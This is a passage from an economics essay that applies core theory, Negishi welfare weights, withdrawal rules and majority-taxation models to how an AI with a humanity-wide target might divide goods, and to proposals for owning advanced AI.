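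Suppose a single A owns all of good *x*, one unit, and a continuum of Bs together own one unit of good *y*. The monopolist and a share *m* of the Bs can reach a total utility of $\sqrt{m}$ by themselves, and Bs without the monopolist can reach nothing. If the monopolist gets *a* and the Bs divide $1-a$ equally, the coalition blocks when

$$\sqrt{m} > a + m(1-a), \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad a < \sqrt{m}\,(1-a).$$

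This is true for some *m* below 1 exactly when *a* is less than ½. The core therefore runs from the market outcome, where the monopolist gets half, to the outcome where the monopolist gets everything. Adding more Bs doesn't shrink it. When there were many As, a B who was doing badly could make a deal with one A at the expense of another, but now there is only one A.

This lopsidedness is general. Shitovitz (1973), in *Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, proved that in the core of any market with some large traders and a continuum of small ones, small traders never "gain money", meaning that the bundle each receives is worth no more than the one they brought. If one laboratory held all the computing power, premise 3 would fail, but the new stable outcomes would favour the laboratory rather than allow redistribution to ordinary people, and some would be very unequal. Einy, Moreno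 and Shitovitz (1999) write that in most monopolies the core contains both competitive outcomes and outcomes that exploit the small traders.

The core can even contain worse outcomes for small traders than an ordinary monopoly would produce. In the example, a monopolist who can only choose how much *x* to sell does best by selling a tiny amount for half of all the *y*, which gives the monopolist a utility of just under 0.707. In the core, the monopolist can get anything up to 1. In *Monopoly in Bilateral Exchange*, Busetto, Codognato and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that when a monopolist faces a continuum of small traders, for any monopoly outcome there is a core allocation that the monopolist prefers and that is no better for the small traders.

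Being large can also hurt a trader. Shitovitz asked whether a single large trader always does at least as well in the core as in the competitive equilibrium that is worst for it. *Antitrust in the Edgeworth Box* (Busetto, Codognato and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Aumann answered no in 1973, with three examples of "disadvantageous" monopolies, and took this as a sign that the core doesn't capture a monopolist's power very well. *Advantageous monopolies* (1977) shows that, when all the small traders are of one type, such cases can't arise if the core allocation treats those traders equally or if they all have the same homogeneous preferences, meaning preferences that depend only on the proportions in which they hold the goods.

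Shitovitz proved that if there are two large traders of the same type, instead of a single monopolist, the core contains only competitive allocations. Suppose two As own half of the *x* each, and an allocation gives them 0.3 each and the Bs 0.4 in total. One A could leave with 60% of the Bs, and together they would have $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.6}$, or 0.548, to divide, which is more than the 0.54 the allocation gives them. The rival can be small, since an A who owns 1% of the *x* can do the same with 1.2% of the Bs.

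The HET Website's *Atoms Revisited* illustrates this with a town that has a hundred-room hotel and a three-room hotel. If the big hotel charges $100 and the small one $50, the small one can drop its three guests and offer their rooms to three of the big hotel's guests for $70. The small hotel and its new guests all gain, so the old prices were not in the core. But as the site points out, the big hotel could then take in the three guests who lost their rooms. This doesn't matter in the theory, because one coalition that would gain is enough to block. In practice a three-room hotel poses little threat to one with a hundred rooms, so I would not expect a small laboratory to hold a dominant one to market terms just because Shitovitz's theorem applies.

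Two rivals are of the same type only if they want the same things and own goods in the same proportions. Two states with opposed aims are therefore of different types, as are a firm that owns the chips and a firm that owns the power stations. If the rivals made a binding agreement to act together, they would become one atom again, as Edgeworth expected of trade unions and other blocs.

Small owners can have the same effect as a rival. Gabszewicz and Mertens (1971), in *An Equivalence Theorem for the Core of an Economy*, proved that the core contains only competitive allocations if the atoms are not "too" big. According to the HET Website, the atoms' share of each type, summed over all types, must be at most 1, or less than 1 if there is only one atom. If a laboratory owned 90% of the computing power and thousands of small owners with the same preferences held the rest, the total would be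 0.9 and the theorem would apply. If one company also made up 20% of the owners of energy, the total would be 1.1 and the theorem would not apply. Models that anyone can download might create a fringe of small owners, provided that the people who run them also own the hardware.

A state or a laboratory may not be an atom, since it consists of many people. Jacques Drèze and Gabszewicz proposed treating an atom as a syndicate, a group whose members leave all decisions to a representative. Werner Hildenbrand objected that every member would then need the same preferences and endowment, and would have to receive the same bundle. Citizens of a large country differ in all these respects. The country would be an atom if and only if its government could stop regions or firms within it from leaving separately with their own resources.

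### A different good for every person

Aumann wrote that his theorem holds for "many or few" goods, meaning any finite number, which is tiny compared with a continuum of people. An AI might make as many goods as there are people, with a different tutor, medicine or companion for each person.

To see why the number of goods matters, suppose that eight billion people form four billion pairs like Anna and Ben, and that each person wants only the two goods that their own pair owns. Nobody has an alternative to their partner, so every division that was stable for Anna and Ben alone is still stable, and the core doesn't shrink. Similarly, the coalition size that Barman and Echenique's bound requires grows in proportion to the number of goods, so with as many goods as people it exceeds the whole population.

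The pairs break Aumann's assumption that everyone wants more of every good. Tourky and Yannelis (2001), in *Markets with Many More Agents than Commodities*, constructed an economy that satisfies the standard assumptions and still has a core allocation that isn't competitive. There is one good for each point on the line, and consumer *t* has an extreme desire for good *t*. To improve on the allocation, a coalition would have to give each member some of their own personal good. But the usual way of adding up bundles works only for allocations that can be approximated using a finite number of different bundles. Such allocations give almost everyone none of their own personal good, so no coalition has an admissible way to improve and the allocation stays in the core.

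Tourky and Yannelis trace the failure to this technical requirement, and many improvements would exist under a looser way of adding up. They suggest that a similar result might hold for large finite economies but do not prove it. Their example is therefore weaker evidence about a real economy than the pairs are, although the pairs rely on an extreme assumption about what people want.

Tourky and Yannelis show that the theorem still holds with infinitely many goods if a countable list of bundles comes arbitrarily close to every possible bundle. In their counterexample, every personal good is equally different from every other. Personalised tutors probably aren't like that, since a tutor made for one child would suit many similar children almost as well.

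It also matters what people would trade if they left. If an AI makes everyone's personal good out of the same computing power and energy, a breakaway coalition needs only those inputs to make the personal goods itself. One could then treat people as having preferences over the inputs, and there would be far fewer goods than people. Aumann's model has no production, though he presumed that one could extend it. The condition is a more serious problem when a personal good depends on a particular other person, as when an AI companion imitates a friend who must consent to it. The two people are then in Anna and Ben's position, and the terms between them remain unsettled however large the population is.

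## Whose interests a market-like target weighs, and by how much

When the core of a large economy does shrink to the market outcomes, a stable target has to produce one of them, but it doesn't have to use a market. A coalition compares what it gets with what it could get by leaving, regardless of how the AI arrived at the allocation. An AI that knew what everybody owned and wanted could calculate a market outcome and hand over the goods directly, with no prices or trade. The hard part would be finding out what people want, which they reveal in a market as they buy and sell.

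Economists often calculate equilibria by having a computer maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, rather than by simulating trade. An AI's target could take the same form, with weights that determine how much each principal's interests count.

### The two welfare theorems

The two theorems that Debreu placed at the centre of welfare economics rest on different assumptions. The first, that market outcomes are efficient, assumes that people always want more, take prices as given, and can trade everything that affects them. The second, that any efficient allocation is a market outcome for some endowments, assumes that preferences and production are convex.

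Neither theorem gives a reason to prefer one efficient allocation to another. Choosing between them requires weights that set how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. If utilities are concave (so that each extra unit of a good adds no more than the last), every efficient allocation maximises some weighted sum of utilities, so an AI that maximises such a sum can reach any of them, depending on the weights it uses.

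### Negishi's weights

Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, worked out which weights correspond to a market. Suppose a planner gives person *i* the weight $\alpha_i$ and maximises $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i(x_i)$ with the goods available. At the maximum, an extra unit of good *j* must be worth the same to the planner whoever gets it. Call this common value $p_j$. For everyone who consumes the good,

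$$\alpha_i \frac{\partial U_i}{\partial x_{ij}} = p_j.$$

Now suppose the same person is shopping at the prices $p_j$. They buy each good until its marginal utility is proportional to its price:

$$\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial x_{ij}} = \delta_i \, p_j,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the person's marginal utility of income, or what one more unit of money would be worth to them. The two conditions agree when $\alpha_i = 1/\delta_i$. The planner therefore reproduces a market outcome if each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income. Economists call these *Negishi weights*.

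Endowments affect the weights through people's budgets. Any set of positive weights produces an efficient allocation and a set of implied prices, but at those prices some people's bundles usually cost more than their endowments are worth, and other people's cost less. Negishi's method lowers the weights of people who overspend and raises the weights of those who underspend. Negishi proved that some set of weights balances every budget. The resulting allocation is a competitive equilibrium, so his proof also showed that an equilibrium exists.

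For example, suppose Clara owns 9 loaves and Dan owns 1, there are no other goods, and each person's utility is the logarithm of their loaves. If the weights are $w_C$ and $w_D$, the planner maximises

$$w_C \ln c + w_D \ln (10 - c),$$

which gives Clara $c = 10\,w_C/(w_C + w_D)$ loaves. Equal weights give them 5 each. Weights of 3 to 1 give Clara 7.5 and Dan 2.5. Only weights of 9 to 1 leave them with the 9 and 1 they started with.

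Moving from 9 loaves for Clara and 1 for Dan to 5 each would raise Dan's utility by 1.61 and lower Clara's by 0.59, so total utility would rise. But Clara can block this change by herself, because she can leave with her 9 loaves. With only one good, nobody can gain from trade, so the core contains only the allocation in which everyone keeps what they own. With more goods, a result this precise requires a large population, but the weights then follow from the convergence theorems in the same way.

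Suppose Clara also owns 9 apples and Dan 1. Clara likes both goods equally, with utility $\tfrac12 \ln(\text{loaves}) + \tfrac12 \ln(\text{apples})$, and Dan prefers bread, with utility $0.8 \ln(\text{loaves}) + 0.2 \ln(\text{apples})$. An AI that maximises the weighted sum, again with weights of 9 to 1, gives Dan 1.51 loaves and 0.43 apples and Clara the rest. They would reach the same allocation by trading in a competitive market, where an apple would cost about 0.89 loaves. Both are better off than before, but Dan still has about a tenth of the wealth.

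In this example each person owns the same share of every good, and the weights are simply those shares. Toda and Walsh (2024), in *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium*, trace a general version of this to Eisenberg and Chipman: if people own everything in fixed proportions and their preferences depend only on the proportions of goods, the market maximises the sum of the logarithms of their utilities, weighted by wealth. (With equal shares, this is the same as maximising Nash welfare.)

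### One dollar, one vote

Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, describe the market's weights as "one dollar one vote". They point out that a person who has more at equilibrium has lower marginal utility, so that person's utility needs a higher weight to justify the allocation.

The ratio of 9 to 1 depends on the logarithm, however. If utility were the square root of the number of loaves, the weights that leave Clara and Dan where they are would be 3 to 1. If it were minus one divided by the number of loaves, they would be 81 to 1. The allocation is the same in each case because a market depends only on how each person ranks bundles. Even with logarithmic utility, multiplying Clara's utility by 9 would make the weights equal. So to claim that the market favours the rich, one needs a scale for comparing Clara's utility with Dan's.

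Argenziano and Gilboa take their scale from Edgeworth, who proposed that the smallest improvement a person can notice should count the same for everyone. Weber's law in psychology is that the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is proportional to its size. If it holds for goods, utility is logarithmic. If people are also equally sensitive to at least one good, their market weights are proportional to how much of that good they have. This scale is disputable, but on any scale where an extra loaf is worth more to Dan than to Clara, the market weights favour Clara.

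Weighted sums also need concave utilities to work properly. In the two-type economy, with utility $\sqrt{xy}$, every efficient split between the As and the Bs gives the same total, so equal weights cannot single out the market outcome. To do that, an AI would have to maximise the sum of the logarithms of the utilities. *Yquilibrium* (2023) gives an example where maximising a weighted sum fails to find the efficient allocations, with utilities such as $x\sqrt{y}$ that grow more than proportionally with the bundle. Negishi assumes that one can rescale each person's utility to make it concave.

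### A precedent in climate economics

Economists have built Negishi weights into models that inform decisions for the whole world. *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies* (Nordhaus and Yang, 1996) introduced RICE, which divides the world into ten regions and calculates how much each should cut its carbon emissions. Each region's utility is logarithmic in consumption per person. In the model's data, income per person in China in 1990 was 2% of the American level. If consumption was proportional to income, a weight that cancels out diminishing returns would count an American's utility roughly fifty times as much as a Chinese person's.

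Modellers used Negishi weights because they wanted advice about carbon rather than a plan for global redistribution. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, explains that a regional model that maximises an unweighted sum of utilities will equalise incomes across the world, because a dollar adds more utility in a poor region. One group of modellers, quoted by Stanton, wrote that without the weights climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment."

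Stanton's main criticism is that the weights freeze the current distribution of income between regions, and that few users of the models know this. She also finds the weights inconsistent. The models count a dollar as worth less to future generations because they will be richer, which is a reason to spend less on the climate now, but do not count a dollar as worth less to rich regions today. One of the remedies she suggests is to publish results with and without the weights, so that policymakers can see what difference they make.

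Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, uses RICE to compare equal weights with Negishi weights. He rules out transfers between countries in both cases, so the weights affect only climate policy. If every country must have the same carbon price, equal weights make it about 15% higher in 2025. Most of this increase comes from Africa, which has the highest marginal damages and the fastest population growth. If prices can differ, equal weights raise them in rich countries and lower them in poor ones, and total emissions are 21% lower than with Negishi weights. Lang also shows theoretically that equal weights could have made climate policy weaker if damages and costs had been distributed differently across countries. But the weights do matter for decisions that involve no redistribution, and an AI with a humanity-wide target would make many of these.

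RICE also departs from Negishi's theorem by changing regions' weights over time. With one fixed weight per region, the model produced unrealistically large flows of capital, so Nordhaus and Yang limited the flows and reset the weights in every period so that carbon permits would cost the same everywhere. Lang reports later work showing that these changing weights distort how much regions save and that the result isn't Pareto efficient. If a person's weight rises next year, the planner will give them more to consume next year, even if they would rather consume now. An AI that updated people's weights as their fortunes changed would make the same mistake.

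### Are the weights only a description?

Defenders of the weights reply that the weights describe an equilibrium and don't rank anybody's worth. Nordhaus and Yang write that they chose the weights "not as a brief for the existing international distribution" but as a starting point for analysing policies in the actual world economy. Argenziano and Gilboa add that Negishi mainly wanted a mathematical tool for proving that an equilibrium exists, and that markets leave existing inequality in place rather than create it. Clara and Dan's economy supports the claim about markets, since it has no trade and all its inequality is in the endowments.

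The reply works for a forecast, because Negishi weights are the right ones for predicting what a market would do, whether or not anyone approves of the result. It works less well for a target, because an AI acts on its target. Lang observes that a normative conclusion from such weights requires a normative justification for them. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* series also argues that political limits on redistribution don't justify the weights, because even where redistribution cannot happen, a good government would still count everyone's utility equally when it evaluates other policies.

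*Value Preserving Welfare Weights for Social Optimization Problems* (Anagnostopoulos, Carceles-Poveda and Tauman, 2018) is one attempt at a normative justification. It starts from axioms about how much a bundle of goods contributes to welfare, and chooses weights so that what a person's endowment contributes to society is proportional to what the final allocation contributes to that person. In standard economies these are the Negishi weights. But this treats owning something as contributing it, as the Shapley value did in Aumann's economy, so it will not persuade people who think Clara has no special claim to her 9 loaves.

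The argument from stability instead justifies the weights on the ground that Clara will leave if she gets less, whether or not she deserves more. But then the designer has no reason to put the weights into the AI's target. Lang recommends choosing the weights on ethical grounds and treating feasibility limits as separate constraints. Under this approach, the AI would weigh everyone equally and maximise total utility subject to the constraint that no coalition wants to leave.

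In the original example, both methods give Clara 9 loaves and Dan 1. Suppose the AI then finds ten more loaves that neither of them could get by leaving. An AI with weights of 9 to 1 would give Clara 18 loaves and Dan 2. An AI with equal weights and a constraint would give them 10 each, which is still more than Clara could get alone. So even if stability requires a market-like outcome today, it doesn't follow that the AI should value people as the market does. An AI with Negishi weights would keep favouring the rich even when nobody was threatening to leave.

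### More than one market outcome

An economy can also have several competitive equilibria, and the core in a large population then contains all of them. According to the HET Website, Edgeworth assumed that there was only one, which let him describe the result of perfect competition as fully determinate. Shapley and Shubik (1977) give a numerical counterexample in *An Example of a Trading Economy With Three Competitive Equilibria*.

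Toda and Walsh describe a simpler one. Suppose Eva and Finn each own 10 loaves and 10 apples. Eva cares mostly about apples and Finn mostly about loaves, with utilities

$$U_E = 0.1\,u(\text{loaves}) + 0.9\,u(\text{apples}), \qquad U_F = 0.9\,u(\text{loaves}) + 0.1\,u(\text{apples}),$$

where $u(x) = x - x^2/30$. Three different prices balance supply and demand:

| Price of an apple, in loaves | Eva's loaves and apples | Finn's loaves and apples | Eva's utility | Finn's utility | Negishi weights, Eva to Finn |
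|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 8.5 and 14.8 | 11.5 and 5.2 | 7.36 | 6.81 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 1 | 6 and 14 | 14 and 6 | 7.20 | 7.20 | 1 to 1 |
| 3.25 | 5.2 and 11.5 | 14.8 and 8.5 | 6.81 | 7.36 | 1 to 4.9 |

Eva and Finn own exactly the same things, and without trade each would have a utility of 6.67. But a market could favour either of them by a factor of nearly five, or neither. All three allocations stay in the core however many copies of Eva and Finn there are, because no coalition can block a market outcome. An AI that searched for Negishi weights by adjusting an initial guess might therefore favour Eva or Finn because of that guess.

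This gives a designer some freedom, but usually not much. Toda and Walsh note that for almost all endowments the number of equilibria is finite, so the designer chooses from a list rather than a continuous range. They consider quadratic utility arguably pathological, although they also cite examples with more conventional preferences. The equilibrium is unique if a rise in one good's price always increases demand for every other good, and Nordhaus and Yang found no sign of multiple equilibria in RICE. When there are several equilibria, stability gives no reason to prefer one, so the designer could choose the one with the highest unweighted total. For Eva and Finn, this is the equal outcome, which totals 14.40, compared with 14.17 for each of the other two. Clara and Dan have only one equilibrium, so a designer who wants to help Dan would have to change who owns the loaves.

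## Redistribution and what people may take with them when they leave

Clara can block a transfer to Dan because she can leave with her 9 loaves. If a court, a tax office or an army could stop her from taking them, she would still own the loaves but could no longer block the transfer. Which allocations are stable therefore depends on what people can use after leaving, not on what they own.

A *withdrawal rule* fixes what a coalition may take with it when it leaves. If the rule lets person *i* take the bundle $d_i$, then $d_i$ replaces $\omega_i$ in the condition for blocking, and a coalition $S$ can offer its members any bundles $y_i$ such that

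$$\sum_{i \in S} y_i = \sum_{i \in S} d_i.$$

Suppose the $d_i$ add up to exactly what the economy contains. Then the convergence proofs work as before, and in a large economy the core shrinks to the competitive equilibria that start from $d$ instead of $\omega$. Since almost any efficient allocation is a competitive equilibrium for some endowments, a designer who could choose the withdrawal rule could make almost any efficient allocation stable.

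### One economy under three rules

Suppose the economy consists of many pairs of people like Clara and Dan. Clara holds 9 machines and Dan holds 1. Each machine makes one unit of goods a year, whoever runs it, so each pair produces 10 units a year.

| Withdrawal rule | What Clara gets by leaving | What Dan gets by leaving | Stable divisions of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers keep what they own | 9 | 1 | Only 9 and 1 |
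| Each leaver takes an equal share | 5 | 5 | Only 5 and 5 |
| Leavers take nothing and can build nothing | 0 | 0 | Every division |

If leavers keep what they own, every Clara can get 9 and every Dan can get 1 on their own. These amounts add up to the whole 10, so 9 and 1 is the only stable division. If each leaver takes an equal share of all the machines, the same reasoning makes 5 and 5 the only stable division. The Dans would then leave an AI that gave Clara 6 and Dan 4, even though 4 is 3 more than they could get under the first rule. If leavers take nothing and can build nothing, nobody can gain by leaving. A division of 10 and 0 is then as stable as 5 and 5, so stability doesn't guarantee anyone a share, and whoever controls the AI chooses the division.

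Other rules give outcomes in between. Suppose half of everyone's machines belong to a common pool, and anyone who leaves takes the other half of their own machines plus an equal share of the pool. Clara would leave with 4.5 + 2.5 = 7 machines and Dan with 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, so the only stable division gives Clara 7 and Dan 3. A 50% tax whose revenue is shared equally gives the same result. The tax lasts because people can't escape it by leaving. Some countries already tax the assets of people who emigrate.

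Premise 5, that redistribution is unstable, therefore needs the extra assumption that leavers keep what they own. But a designer can't change what leavers keep just by announcing a different rule. If the Claras could keep their machines by force, $d$ would still be 9 and 1 whatever the law. In Guimaraes and Sheedy's *A model of equilibrium institutions* (2010), the rules are themselves an outcome, set by the people in power to suit themselves and limited by the threat of rebellion. Perroni and Scharf (2003), in *Viable Tax Constitutions*, similarly object that economists have treated the power to tax as something individuals irrevocably hand to government, when a tax survives only if the public complies with it.

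### Feudal, capitalist and socialist rules

In *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class* (1982), the economist John Roemer used withdrawal rules to define exploitation. Marxists say capitalists exploit workers, and many other economists reply that nobody exploits anybody in a competitive market, because everyone gains from trade. Roemer argues that the two sides are usually comparing the market with different alternatives.

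Under Roemer's definition, the rest of society exploits a coalition if the coalition would do better under some specified alternative, the rest of society would do worse under it, and the rest of society dominates the coalition. The second condition rules out cases in which both sides would gain or lose together, as when they share the benefits of large-scale production. Roemer leaves dominance undefined and works with the other two conditions. He then proves that the efficient allocations without exploitation are exactly the core, provided that two separate groups can never get more apart than together.

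His three kinds of exploitation correspond to three withdrawal rules. For *feudal* exploitation, leavers take their own endowments, as in the ordinary core. Serfs had family plots but also had to work on the lord's land, so if they had left with their plots, they would have had the same means of production and less work. For *capitalist* exploitation, leavers take an equal share of all property that can change hands, and keep their own skills. For *socialist* exploitation, they take an equal share of skills as well.

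Suppose 6 of Clara's 9 units come from machines and 3 from her skill, while Dan's 1 unit comes entirely from his skill. The feudal rule makes 9 and 1 the only division without exploitation. The capitalist rule gives each of them machines that produce 3 units, so Clara should have 6 and Dan 4. The socialist rule gives 5 and 5. A competitive market leaves them with 9 and 1, so it involves no feudal exploitation. Roemer thinks most economists mean only that there is no feudal exploitation when they deny that capitalism is exploitative.

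The parties can also disagree about facts. A capitalist might say that workers who left with their share of the machines would be worse off without the capitalist's skill at organising production. If that is true, Roemer accepts that there is no capitalist exploitation. The leading AI companies could similarly argue that an equal share of the world's chips would be worth little to people who didn't know how to train a model. Lords claimed that serfs needed their military protection. Roemer answers that one serf might lose by leaving alone, but enough serfs leaving together could defend themselves.

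Roemer's choice of rules is partly a matter of judgement. Under his capitalist rule, a skilled entrepreneur who saves her earnings and buys machines is an exploiter, but a highly paid technician who spends everything isn't. An alternative rule would share out machines in proportion to the labour people supply. Roemer says no formal argument favours his version, and he defends it on the grounds that socialist societies seemed to be aiming at equal shares per person.

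His withdrawals are also hypothetical. The payoff that a rule assigns to a coalition may be only what some observer thinks it deserves, and he doesn't assume that anyone would hand it over. So Dan may have a complaint under the capitalist rule but no way to leave with half the machines. To predict whether a shared AI will last, we need to know which rule the world would actually apply.

### Competitive equilibrium from equal incomes

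When there is more than one good, people who start with equal shares can trade and end up consuming different things. Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, called an allocation fair if it is efficient and nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own. Thomson explains in the survey *Fair Allocation Rules* that the simplest way to get such an allocation is to divide everything equally and let a competitive market run. Everybody then has the same budget, so anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it.

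Suppose again that Clara and Dan have 10 loaves and 10 apples between them, and that Clara likes both goods equally while Dan prefers bread. If each starts with 5 of both, an apple trades for 0.54 loaves. Clara ends up with 3.8 loaves and 7.1 apples, and Dan with 6.2 loaves and 2.9 apples. Both prefer this to 5 and 5, and neither would swap bundles with the other. In a large economy of Claras and Dans, this is the only allocation in the core if each person who leaves may take an equal share of everything, because it is the market outcome when everyone starts with an equal share.

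Thomson treats equal division as a reference point and avoids saying that people are entitled to an equal share. He also reports that when people have to produce the goods and some are more productive than others, there may be no allocation that is both efficient and free of envy. Efficiency may require the more productive people to work more, and the pay that makes up for this may leave the others envious. This is a serious limitation, but it would matter less if machines did nearly all the work.

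### When a majority can tax the rest

Some withdrawal rules depend on the size of the group. In a democracy, only a group with most of the votes can form a government and tax everybody else. *Power and Taxes* (Aumann and Kurz, 1977) models this. Each person has an income and a concave utility for money, and majorities decide taxes, but a basic right protects each person from simple confiscation. *Why Do Some Goods Bear Higher Taxes than Others?* (Osborne, 1984) explains how the right works. Any majority can seize the whole income of everyone else, but a minority can destroy its own income first, for example by going on strike. Nobody carries out these threats, but everyone knows about them when negotiating taxes.

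The core is a poor guide to these negotiations because it doesn't give a believable tax system whether or not people can destroy their income. If they can, a majority that breaks away can count only on its own income, because the minority will destroy the rest. So if a tax moved income from the Claras to the Dans, all the Claras and a few of the Dans could form a majority, leave the other Dans behind, and do better on their own income. The core then contains only the untaxed incomes of 9 and 1, as if there were no vote. If people can't destroy their income, any majority can take everything, so the core is empty, as in Serrano's example of majority rule.

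Aumann and Kurz used the Shapley value instead, following a bargaining theory of John Harsanyi's. In Osborne's account, every group first announces what it will do if talks fail, choosing the threat that will get its members the best deal. Everyone then negotiates in light of these threats, and the Shapley value represents the result. Unlike the core, the value reflects what a minority stands to lose. Osborne concedes that it has less theoretical support when people can't transfer utility directly, but he thinks no other solution comes close to capturing bargaining among many parties.

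The calculation is short if we measure utility in goods. Suppose people join a group one at a time in random order, and each receives what they add to it.

- While the group is a minority it has nothing, since the majority outside would take its income or force it to destroy it. So people who join in the first half add nothing.
- People who join in the second half each add their own income.
- One person's arrival turns the group into a majority and secures half of everybody's income. Everyone has the same chance of being this person, so the chance is worth half the average income to each of them.

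Everyone therefore gets half their own income plus half the average. Clara gets 4.5 + 2.5 = 7, and Dan gets 0.5 + 2.5 = 3. This is a 50% tax with equal payments to everyone. The common pool led to the same outcome through a rule about leaving, while here it comes from voting power.

When utility is concave, the tax is higher. Osborne gives a formula for people with utility proportional to $x^\beta$, with β between 0 and 1, if a group needs a share α of the votes to impose taxes:

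$$\text{tax rate} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1-(1-\beta)\alpha}.$$

With simple majority rule, α is ½ and the rate is $1/(1+\beta)$. If utility is the square root of income, the rate is 67%, which leaves Clara with 6.33 and Dan with 3.67. As β approaches zero, the rate approaches 100%. A person with a smaller β gains little from having more but loses a lot by ending up with nothing, so they will give up more to avoid losing everything. Aumann and Kurz found that the marginal rate under majority rule is always at least 50%. If imposing taxes requires two-thirds of the votes, the rate in the square-root case falls from 67% to 50%.

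Osborne also lets people have unequal political weight. People with more weight pay less tax. If weight rises more than proportionally with wealth, because the rich are better at lobbying, the system becomes regressive and poor people subsidize rich ones.

The basic result also holds when there is more than one good. *Power and Taxes in a multi-commodity economy* (Aumann and Kurz, 1977) shows that, with a continuum of people, it makes no difference whether the government collects taxes in goods or in money. But *Voting for Public Goods* (Aumann, Kurz and Neyman, 1983) shows that voting doesn't affect which public goods a society produces if people own resources privately and nobody can exclude anyone else from the goods. So a majority's power over who gets an AI's labour may not extend to what the AI does for everybody at once.

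### Property that its owners cannot destroy

People can refuse to work, but landowners can't withhold their land, because a majority could seize it and farm it. Osborne finds that the compromise taxes land more heavily than labour for this reason. Under simple majority rule the marginal tax on land is 100%, so a person's final wealth doesn't depend on how much land they own. The tax on labour is somewhat lower than it would be if owners could destroy their land. If everyone's utility is $(\text{labour} \times \text{land})^{0.4}$, his formulas give 49% on labour, compared with 56% on both goods if land could be destroyed.

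In the pair economy, suppose that Clara can't destroy her machines. The person whose arrival creates a majority now secures all the machines instead of half, and nobody who joins later adds anything. Since everyone is equally likely to be this person, everyone gets 5. Osborne (1979) proves more generally, in his doctoral thesis *An Analysis of Power in Exchange Economies*, that in one class of economies, if a majority can take everything and owners can't prevent it, the outcomes are the competitive equilibria in which everyone has the same wealth. So majority power can lead to the same allocation as an equal-share withdrawal rule.

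It therefore matters whether computing power is more like labour or land. A government can send soldiers to a data centre, as it can to a field. But if the owners could disable the chips remotely, the data centre would count as labour in the model, and Clara would get 7 instead of 5, even if the owners never disabled anything.

Rewarding threats is worrying because, as Diffractor observes in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the family of solutions that includes this use of the Shapley value encourages everyone to invent nastier ways of hurting each other in order to negotiate better. In a two-person bargain, if one side acquires an option that costs it nothing and that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first can demand $500. Diffractor suggests starting negotiations from what each side would actually want to do if talks failed. But there are usually many such starting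 points, and Diffractor admits having no principled way to choose among them or to extend the idea to many players.

### Ownership of advanced AI

Proposals for who should own advanced AI don't usually mention a withdrawal rule, but each implies one. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more corporations develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able enough to transform the whole economy. People and governments everywhere could buy shares, possibly with a cap on each country's holding, such as 20%. The host government would set safety rules but promise not to seize the corporations. In a later version, Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo".

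Under the proposal, people keep what they own, and many of its provisions aim to enforce that rule. Governments would commit themselves not to nationalise the company or single it out for punitive taxes. The company would spread its data centres over several countries so that no single government could take them all. If the United States broke its promises, other governments could seize the data centres on their territory as a last resort. Bostrom also mentions a mechanism that would let enough parties together disable critical hardware remotely, which would make machines something like labour.

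Shareholders, however, would keep only part of what ownership gave Clara. They could sell their shares, but they couldn't take their part of the technology and build a competing project. States are the groups that could leave and build their own, and Bostrom expects that some rivals might do so even if they held a lot of shares. He hopes that a stake in the profits would reduce their urgency.

Bostrom defends the proposal partly on grounds of equality, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient for the world's wealth is about 0.89, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for shares. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave each American an equal stake, the coefficient would be 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would have no stake. If everyone alive had an equal stake, it would be 0. But Bostrom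 thinks that more inclusive organisations might not give current power-holders and potential funders enough reason to take part. He also concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model, though he doubts that they would have more under the realistic alternatives.

An international monopoly implies a very different rule. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, and looks for a project with a legal or practical monopoly on developing AGI. If the monopoly worked, a country that left could not build AGI itself, and its payoff would depend on what the project let it keep. That comes close to the rule under which every division of the 10 was stable, including 10 and 0. The proposal also aims to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship, which makes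 sense because the members' ability to leave would no longer do much to protect them.

Another idea is to give everyone an equal share of AI computing power or AI profits, which is separate from giving everyone an equal vote over what the AI does. Suppose an AI pays Clara and Dan 5 each, but Clara still owns 9 machines that she could withdraw. People like Clara will leave because they can do better by taking their machines elsewhere. For the payments to last, everyone must own the machines in equal parts, or something must stop people like Clara from withdrawing theirs.

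Shares of computing power keep their value better than shares of profit when a group leaves, provided that its members can use their computing power elsewhere. The group could then run its own AI on its members' shares. A claim on profits is worth something only while the company exists and the authorities enforce the claim. Equal shares also become unequal over time if people can sell them. If Dan sells his share to Clara, an ownership rule will protect Clara's larger holding, and the next redistribution will face the same objection as the first.

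### When labour is worth little

Under the keep-what-you-own rule, most people's main endowment is their ability to work. Suppose Dan has no machines and earns his 1 unit as a wage for running Clara's. Nobody else can run them, so he can demand the whole unit he adds. Then an AI learns to do his job at a cost of 0.1. Clara can now produce 9.9 without him, and since nobody in the core gets more than they add, Dan can't get more than 0.1, even though he is as good at his job as before. If AI also made the machines a hundred times more productive, he still couldn't get more than 0.1, as long as an AI could replace him at that cost.

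The core guarantees a person what he could make on his own or with people like him. That would be worth a lot to a farmer with land, but most workers could produce little without buildings, land and equipment that belong to somebody else. A billion such people could leave a shared AI and trade with one another, but they would have little property to take with them.

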